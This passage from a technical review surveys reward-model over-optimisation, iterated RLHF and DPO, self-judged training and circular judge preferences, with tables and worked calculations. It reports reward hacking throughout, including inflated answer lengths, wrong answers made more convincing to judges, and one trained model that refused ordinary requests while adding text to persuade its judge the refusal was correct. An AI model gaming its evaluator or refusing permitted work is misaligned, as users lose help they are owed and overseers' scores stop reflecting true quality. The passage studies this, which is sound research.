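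| Distance d | KL divergence | One reward model | Two in turn | Four in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| 15 | 225 | 4.4 | 14.8 | 25.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.1 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| 25 | 625 | −5.5 | 11.9 | 29.2 |

Freezing the reward model does little harm while the trained model stays close to the base model, but much more when it moves further away. At d = 20, the difference in score between using one reward model and using four is almost four times the highest score that one reward model can produce.

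Gao and colleagues derived this gain but didn't test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same for every new reward model, and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. The second assumption is plausible because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. But the formula can't be right for very large k, because it predicts that, at any fixed total distance, the score grows without limit as the rounds become shorter and more numerous. That prediction relies on the score rising extremely steeply at the start of each round, and the researchers expect their curve to break down at very short distances.

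### Four rounds with new reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a refreshed reward model each time. In each round, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and trained a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps.

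Over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score narrowed, and the gold score at a given KL divergence from the base model rose. In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By round four, models that restarted from the base model and trained against a new proxy kept a positive gold score at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every method.

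Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. This also gave later proxies more data, up to four times as much by the last round, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts provide a better test because the amount of data stayed the same. They also did much better than the first proxy, so newer comparisons help even without more data.

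No version kept the original proxy for all four rounds, so the experiment can't show what a second or third round against that proxy would have done. Round one is the study's only test of a fixed critic, and it is a fair comparison for later rounds that restarted from the base model and trained for the same number of steps.

The starting point of each round also made a large difference.

| Start of each round | Result |
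|---|---|
| Base model | Most reliable, with better true scores as the proxies improved |
| Between the last round's starting and final models | Improved steadily on average, but badly over-optimised runs didn't recover |
| Last round's final model | Over-optimised again in round two, and the average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four |

The last row is consistent with the predicted gain from refreshing, because the prediction assumes that rounds are short as well as that each continues from the previous one. In the example above, a round that covers a distance of 20 adds almost nothing and a longer one does harm, so four such rounds in a row would achieve nothing even with a new reward model each time. Refreshing helps only if each round stops while its reward model is still useful. Wolf and colleagues also found that long training had made the model's answers less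 varied, so later reward models had a narrower range of answers to score.

Restarting from the base model discards useful changes along with harmful ones, so the researchers expect it to limit what further rounds can achieve. The in-between start improved a lot with larger proxy reward models (160 million parameters) and might eventually catch up. However, all these models are tiny by current standards, and the gold reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment.

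### Refreshing in practice

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes iterative training as a process that retrains the reward model on human preferences in every round, and lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems trained this way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small updates to the reward model during training, based on feedback from the model being trained. The paper reports that this makes training more robust and raises the performance it can reach.

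Over-optimisation has also affected a released product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model for conversations with characters, and attributes the failure of version 12 to overfitting to the reward model. When people compared a new version with its immediate predecessor, they preferred the new one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Even in successful updates, people saw much less improvement than the reward model predicted. These results are evidence about over-optimisation in general and don't isolate the effect of freezing a reward model.

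### Answers that keep getting longer

DPO can also run for several rounds against one scorer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. The first round used GPT-4-ranked pairs from an existing dataset. In the other two, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference, so nothing kept the later models close to the base model.

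By round three, the answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. The researchers describe them as full of meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a version of GPT-4. Judge models tend to score longer answers higher, so a plain win rate can reward padding. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this by estimating how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench also use a model as the judge.

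| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without a penalty, the plain win rate was 12 points above the length-controlled one, so a good part of the apparent progress came from length. (The paper's text gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, apparently by confusing it with this gap.) Length doesn't explain all of the progress, because the length-controlled rate was still far higher than after ordinary DPO. But the Arena-Hard score was lower, so whether three rounds made the model better or worse depends on the test.

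In rounds two and three, the length penalty changes how strongly each pair affects the model. DPO treats each extra token in the preferred answer as if the model already favoured that answer a little more. A pair therefore starts with only about 12% of its maximum effect on the model if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and about 88% if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model can still learn to write longer answers, but it learns much more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

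With the penalty, the average length barely changed over the three rounds and ended almost equal to GPT-4's. The frozen reward model's average score for the answers in each round's pairs rose from −6.57 to −5.28 and then −4.31, while accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 73.7% to 66.4% and then 65.8%. A length penalty removes one way of earning undeserved reward, but it doesn't protect abilities the reward model doesn't measure.

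A stronger length penalty isn't necessarily better. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested three strengths in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their scorer isn't fixed, because it comes from the model being trained. After one round of training on the model's own answers, the length-controlled win rate was 13.3% without a penalty and 18.9% with one that made preferred and rejected answers about equally long on average. Doubling that penalty cut the average length by more than half, and the win rate fell to 14.4%.

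In the same study, Chen and colleagues also froze the answers as well as the labels, by training a second round on the original preference pairs. The length-controlled win rate of one model, Zephyr 7B, fell from 13.4% to 5.0%, below the 12.7% it had before either round. Updating the reference model didn't prevent this. A Llama 3 model improved slightly under the same procedure, so the collapse isn't inevitable. Unlike a fixed set of pairs, a fixed scorer that judges new answers at least responds to the model's current behavior.

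### A peak in the second round

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds of DPO, using the previous round's model as the reference each time. After each round, the model wrote new answers, and UltraRM, a frozen 13-billion-parameter reward model, ranked them for the next round. The trained model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three.

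Fu and Xue used a fixed scorer but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs to imitate mistakes by human raters. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO, for different shares of swapped pairs.

| Swapped pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
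| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With the scorer's own labels, the model was still improving in round three. With 10% of the labels swapped, the drop was only 1.8 points on a test set of 1,000 prompts, which could be chance. On prompts from a different dataset, though, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, almost back to where it started, which is harder to attribute to chance.

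Fu and Xue call this decline over-optimisation, but UltraRM's average score for the model's answers also fell, from 0.621 in round two to 0.589 in round three. The answers got worse even by the critic's own measure, which suggests that errors from the swapped labels had built up in the model.

Their remedy is to average the weights of the models from all earlier rounds into one reference model. With equal shares, the length-controlled win rate reached 31.6% in round three instead of 23.4%. When the method learned each model's share from preference pairs, the rate reached 38.8%.

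A merged reference slows the drift away from the base model but does not stop it. In the earlier example with answers A and B, using the previous model as the reference took A's share to 80% after two rounds, 89% after three and 99.9% after ten. If the reference is instead an equal average of the log-odds of the base model and every later model, A's share is 74%, 78% and 88% after the same numbers of rounds. Averaging weights only roughly averages the log-odds, so the example indicates the direction of the change but not its size.

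Slower drift is probably only part of the explanation. The model trained with learned shares also got a higher score from UltraRM, 0.681 in round three, so it followed the fixed critic better as well as resisting the noise. Even when no labels were swapped, merging raised the win rate in round three from 63.9% to 70.8%.

### How judges age

A fixed judge can lose accuracy because the models it assesses have improved. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with nine judges, made by training three language models with each of three methods. Each judge learned to pick the correct answer from pairs of right and wrong answers to competition maths problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

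All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The main reason was that these answers didn't resemble the ones in the judges' training, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers trained the same nine combinations on the stronger models' answers, eight of them were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones.

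Retraining the judges on the newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Their accuracy on older answers suffered little, changing by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Singh and colleagues also used DPO to continue training existing judges on newer answers. For two of the three models, this worked as well or almost as well as training a new judge on strong answers alone, with gaps of zero and 0.7 points. For the third, the gap was 3.3 points.

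New questions could hurt a judge's performance more than new answers. Most judges did worse on problems that hadn't appeared in their training, in one case by 10.2 points. A loop that reuses the same prompts in every round avoids this drop, but a judge that works well in that loop may be less reliable when the developers add new prompts.

These losses are modest compared with the collapses in true quality under heavy training, partly because none of the stronger models had trained against the judges. Their answers were unfamiliar to the judges but had not been selected for the judges' mistakes. In a training loop, a fixed judge scores answers that are both unfamiliar and selected for its mistakes.

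## Training a model on its own verdicts

In self-judged training, a model answers questions, a copy of it judges the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the answers the copy approved. The method needs no human ratings or answer key. But the model and judge start as the same network, so they may share blind spots.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 40, and the model's four attempts give 45, 45, 48 and 52. The judge approves 45 and rejects 52. DPO then makes 45 more likely relative to 52, though both are wrong.

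The judge can be the starting model, kept frozen, or the newest model in each round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of the second kind, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. If the current model is also the DPO reference and β is 1, the best solution squares each answer's probability and rescales. A model that gives answer A 60% and answer B 40% would then give A 69%, 84% and 96% after one, two and three rounds. With the starting model as a frozen judge, A's share would be 69%, 77% and 84%. Both loops approach 100% A, as in the earlier DPO example, but the changing judge speeds this up because its confidence in A grows each round.

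### Judges that change with the model

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) popularized the use of a judge that changes as the model trains in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to score answers. In each of two self-judged rounds, the latest model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five, and DPO then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

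| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge, although the self-judged rounds added no new examples of judging. It didn't get better at mathematics. Its answers more than doubled in length, which may have raised the win rate. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the later models. They left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

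A judge that changes from round to round doesn't always improve. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a length-controlled version of the method for four rounds, the judge's agreement with humans was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. That paper's own method also trains the model to judge, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this as a remedy for a stagnant judge.

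### Rising approval and flat accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, compares a model's verdicts on its own answers with an answer key. Most of its experiments use Qwen3 models on GSM8K. In each round, the model answered each of 128 training questions four times, the judge accepted or rejected every answer, and DPO trained the model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. A program then checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against the key, which neither the model nor the judge saw.

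With the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%, averaged over three random seeds. Even if the judge had approved every right answer, only about 28% of the approved answers would have been right before training and about 21% afterwards. Training for five rounds gave a similar result, with approval near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

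The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge approves. With the frozen base model as judge, this rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The judge hadn't changed, so training must have made the wrong answers more convincing.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence against self-judging than it looks. Accuracy also failed to rise in a control run that used the correct labels as the reward, so this training setup apparently couldn't teach the model much mathematics, whichever judge supplied the reward. The required answer format also suppressed the models' usual reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model solves 93% of these problems when it can work through them, so it was unusually error-prone in this experiment.

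The effect doesn't appear in every run either. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and stayed level or fell slightly in the other two. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five.

### The risk score

The preprint estimates a setup's exposure with a risk score, which multiplies the judge's initial false approval rate by the model's error rate. The 4-billion-parameter model got 69.5% of a 128-problem sample wrong, and the judge approved 65% of its wrong answers, so the score is 0.695 × 0.65, or about 0.45. This means about 45 of every 100 answers were both wrong and approved before training began, and training can reinforce these errors.

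The table compares the score with the gap between approval and accuracy after training.

| Model | Initial error rate | Initial false approval rate | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5% | 65% | 0.45 | 61 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.0% | 44% | 0.30 | 62 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 57.8% | 60% | 0.35 | 53 points |

The score predicted a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but it ranks these three models poorly. Of these, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score and ended with the largest gap. A judge that starts out fairly strict can evidently become lenient in practice once training leads the model to make the kind of error the judge misses.

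Accuracy alone sets a firmer limit. Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. If a model is right 93% of the time, the gap is at most 7 points, even if the judge approves every answer. Self-judged training is therefore most dangerous on questions the model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where people most want it to improve.

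### Independent judges accept the same errors

Adding judges from other companies was of limited help. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B rated the 4-billion-parameter model's answers alongside the Qwen judge, and an answer counted as approved only if all three accepted it. After training, this panel still approved 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. In the first of these runs, 255 wrong answers gained unanimous approval during training, including 117 that none of the judges had previously accepted. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the smaller Qwen judge had accepted.

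Using the panel as the reward made the panel less reliable. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The model seems to have learned what makes language models in general accept a wrong answer, since the other judges should have caught answers that exploited a quirk of only one.

### Solving the problem before judging

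Making the judge write down its own answer first cut the false approval rate from 71.9% to 1.2% on a 128-problem sample. The judge could still see the model's answer, but approved it only if the two matched. The original prompt had already told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, so those instructions alone weren't enough.

Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after self-judged training. With this method as the training reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the model's accuracy at maths still didn't rise.

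Having the judge write its own solution first only works if it can solve the problem. In a test on programming tasks, judges picked the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first reduced the gap between approval and passing the tests from 38 points to 23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning, since in the Gemma experiments the solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256. The method also needs final answers that can be compared, so it can't be applied directly to essays.

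### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against on open-ended requests. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned first, having learned from the large model's written reasoning. The researchers then froze each judge and trained three small models against it for up to 1,200 steps. These models mostly trained against a judge from another model or version, so this isn't strictly self-judging, but it tests the same weakness.

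Almost every trained model eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from its own judge. With judges that didn't reason, the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, as in the over-optimisation curves for reward models. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

With the two larger reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares five training judges by how well they agree with the reference judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

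| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

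Agreement on ordinary answers predicted the outcome poorly. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest produced models that the reference judge rated highly.

Those high ratings were undeserved. When Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. The reference judge's prompt already included a warning about answers written to win a high score, and further changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

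The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which scores the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard by comparing a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. This 8-billion-parameter model won 89.6% of those comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical questions. A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions.

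With the stronger training judge, the failure therefore took a form that the reference judge couldn't detect. One likely reason is that the reasoning judges had learned to reason like the reference judge, including its weaknesses. Models trained with judges that had learned to reason without its example didn't get high reference scores. A large model therefore works as a measure of true quality only until the model being trained learns to exploit an error that both judges make.

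### Where self-judging improved accuracy

Self-judged training has worked with a frozen judge and no reference answers. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An unchanged copy of the model marked each solution right or wrong. With the most explicit of four judging prompts, performance rose by about 20%, about as much as when a program did the marking. With the other three prompts, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its true score suffered.

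On a set of simple integration problems, the judge made errors in both directions about 10% of the time, but accuracy still improved. The false approval rate rose gradually during training. Simonds and colleagues then trained the model on practice problems it had generated, and its score on a university integration contest rose by 8 points to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%. The contest has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems. Progress then stopped, which they attribute to the unchanged judge.

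Solutions to these tasks are easier to judge than those in the GSM8K experiments. Anyone can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it, whereas checking a word problem usually means solving it again. The judge also saw only the final solution, so the model couldn't gain approval with a persuasive explanation. The risk score is correspondingly lower. The model started at about 54% accuracy on the simple integrals, so with a false approval rate of 10% the score is about 0.05, roughly a ninth of the 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K.

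Results on open-ended tasks are also encouraging, though harder to verify. *Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged itself did nearly as well on four benchmarks as one trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3 32B graded its own medical answers against rubrics, and the judge changed as the model trained. Its scores improved on 82.5% of the samples and its grading didn't deteriorate, but its answers became less concise and harder to read.

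### What reference answers add

A rubric gives the judge outside information, and a reference answer gives it more. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reference answers in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Across 11 models acting as judges, agreement with human choices rose from 73.7% to 79.1% when the judge saw an answer by GPT-4o and had instructions on how to use it. Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B barely changed.

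The researchers next trained two models on answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then judged its own new answers to the same prompts, with or without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and went through one round of DPO. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
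| DeepSeek's answers only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Self-judging achieved 70% to 87% of its improvement without references, so access to them can't explain most of the gain. With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, the result depended on the test. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose by 13.9 points without references and 15.7 with them, but its Arena-Hard score rose by only 1.0 without them and 17.6 with them.

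The judge without references had some outside help, because it had already trained on DeepSeek's answers to the same prompts. A single round also gives a model little opportunity to exploit its judge. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 models as judges, which Liu and colleagues showed can be badly misled, so higher scores don't establish that the answers became more accurate.

References still seem to matter most for questions with right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues divided the benchmark questions by type and found that references helped both models substantially on programming and mathematics, but helped Qwen much less on creative tasks. This fits the GSM8K experiments, in which the judge became reliable once it had an answer to compare with, even one it had worked out itself.

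## A fixed judge whose preferences run in a circle

Giving a judge a reference answer can make each verdict more accurate, but a loop can still fail to settle if the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose a judge compares drafts in pairs and always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A loop that keeps the winner of each comparison will replace B with A, A with C and C with B for as long as the reviser keeps proposing them. Every draft loses to another one, so none is a fixed point, even though the judge's preferences never change. The critic causes these cycles, unlike the ones in the exact-length tasks, which came from the reviser.

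Circular preferences can't arise from a reward model's single scores, but they can when a judge compares answers directly.

### Where the circles come from

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) name two sources of circular preferences in *Back to Blackwell*. One is that a judge compares answers inconsistently on a single criterion. If three answers are about equally good, a judge may choose between them almost arbitrarily. The three pairwise comparisons have eight possible sets of results, two of which are circles, so a judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a circle 25% of the time. If that judge then always repeated its first verdicts, the circle would be permanent.

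The other source is merging several criteria into one verdict. In this example, higher scores are better:

| Draft | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge that picks the draft with more wins therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each criterion ranks the drafts consistently. Adding up the scores would avoid this circle, because each draft totals 6 and all three tie. The circle depends on how the judge combines the criteria, and a model asked for an overall verdict may weigh them differently for each pair.

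Circles of this kind are easy to find in benchmark results. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models by treating measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters. In 51 of 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a circle among three models. The search tried every set of three measures, so this result doesn't show that a typical set produces a circle.

A single model may also switch between rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to choose between pairs of items, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. In one set of moral dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, random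 noise around one ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, but for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the best fit used only one ranking.

### How often judges prefer in circles

Three studies measured how often a judge's verdicts on three answers form a circle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' answers to the same instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested them on summaries.

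| Study | Judge | Circular cases |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence only | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence only | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly more consistent than coin flips. The other rates understate the risk in a loop, which usually compares more than three answers, because each extra answer creates more chances for a circle. Gupta and Kumar used eight summaries per document, which makes 56 sets of three. Depending on the judge and criterion, between a third and two thirds of the 30 documents had at least one circle. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 sets were circular, more than expected by chance.

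Many of these circles probably do little harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and others that 85% to 90% of them involve ties. If the answers are about equally good, moving between them barely changes the quality. A loop can also settle if one answer beats all the others, because the circle then involves only weaker answers. Zhang and colleagues separately counted the prompts where no answer beat all the others. With their judge, Qwen3 14B, this happened often when there were enough answers to compare.

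A judge's consistency between runs is a poor guide to whether its preferences are circular. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in three models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama had the fewest circular preferences, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

### Three answers over sixteen rounds

In a retraining loop, a judge with circular preferences makes the model's most common answer change over time. A win counts as a margin of 1 and a loss as −1. In each round, the judge compares every answer with the model's current mix of answers. Training then multiplies each answer's share of the mix by the exponential of its average margin and rescales the shares to sum to 1.

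Suppose the model starts with 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. A beats B and loses to C, so its average margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. B's is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and C's is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The update therefore multiplies the shares by 1.105, 0.741 and 1.221, which gives 54.2% A, 21.8% B and 24.0% C after rescaling.

| Round | A | B | C | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0300 |
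| 1 | 54.2% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 0.0283 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% | 0.0240 |
| 5 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 66.3% | 0.0187 |
| 8 | 5.3% | 59.4% | 35.3% | 0.0111 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 80.5% | 9.2% | 0.0077 |
| 13 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 1.7% | 0.0038 |
| 16 | 89.5% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 0.0021 |

A leads at first, but the more common A becomes, the more often C wins. C takes the lead in round 3, B in round 8, and A again in round 13. Each leader peaks higher than the last, at 54%, 66%, 80% and 90%. With a consistent reward, the same kind of update would have settled on the best answer.

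The last column shows why the swings widen. Call the three shares p, q and r, so that the average margins are q − r, r − p and p − q. These add up to zero, so multiplying the shares by their exponentials leaves the product pqr unchanged. Rescaling then divides each share by

Z = p·exp(q − r) + q·exp(r − p) + r·exp(p − q)

and the new product is pqr/Z³. Since exp(x) is at least 1 + x,

Z ≥ p + q + r + p(q − r) + q(r − p) + r(p − q) = 1

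because the last three terms cancel. The two sides are equal only if all the margins are zero, which requires equal shares. From any other mix, Z is above 1 and the product falls.

The product is largest, at 1/27 or about 0.037, when the shares are equal, so the model keeps moving away from an even mix. The product can't level off above zero, because Z would then stay above 1 by at least a fixed amount. So eventually at least one answer's share is always close to zero.

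This agrees with earlier work on games. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how, when one player's gain is the other's loss, the same type of update drifts to extreme mixes and fluctuates there. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) found that a version with random sampling spends most of its time near a single option in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

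A real model might not circle forever, because training uses a limited number of samples. If C became so rare that the model stopped producing it while A was leading, nothing would be left to beat A. The loop would then settle on A, but only because C happened to disappear at that moment.

### What makes the loop oscillate

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when such a loop settles. They studied identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that rewards an answer for how often it wins, without assuming that each answer has a score. With p(t) as the model's distribution in round t, their update is

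p(t+1) ∝ reference(t) · exp(β·W)

where W is each answer's chance of beating a sampled opponent. Three settings control the loop:

- **β** is the step size. A larger β means a weaker KL penalty, the reverse of its meaning in DPO.
- **α** sets how far the reference follows the model. The reference is proportional to p(t)^α times a fixed model's distribution to the power 1 − α, so α = 1 means that each round uses the previous model, and α = 0 keeps the reference fixed.
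- **λ** is the share of opponents sampled from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source.

The worked example has α = λ = 1. If the judge picks the winner with probability 1/2 + a, the example also has βa = 1. For instance, the judge could pick the winner 90% of the time (a = 0.4), with β = 2.5.

For a rock-paper-scissors judge whose fixed reference and fixed opponents are an even mix, equal shares are a fixed point. Chen and colleagues prove that this point is unstable, and that the loop oscillates around it without converging, if

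α² + (aβλ)²/3 > 1

Near equal shares, a round shrinks the model's deviation to α times its size and also pushes the model at right angles to the deviation, by aβλ/√3 times the deviation. By Pythagoras' theorem, the left-hand side is therefore the square of the factor by which the round changes the size of the deviation.

| α | λ | βa | Left-hand side | Small swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | grow |
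| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.003 | grow slowly |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | grow |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | die out |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | die out |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | die out |

If the reference always follows the model and some of the opponents come from the model, smaller steps alone can't stabilise the loop, but they do slow it down. Near equal shares, a full lap takes about 12 rounds with βa = 1, and the deviation grows more than fivefold per lap. With βa = 0.1, a lap takes about 109 rounds and the deviation grows by only about 20%. Once α is below 1, the anchor pulls the model part of the way back each round, and this stabilises the loop if the steps are small enough.

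Fixed opponents also help, because each answer has a constant win rate against a mix that never changes, so even a circular judge behaves like a reward model. But the winner then depends on the mix. Against a permanent mix of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, C has the highest margin, and a loop with α = 1 and λ = 0 would settle on C. A different mix could make A or B the winner.

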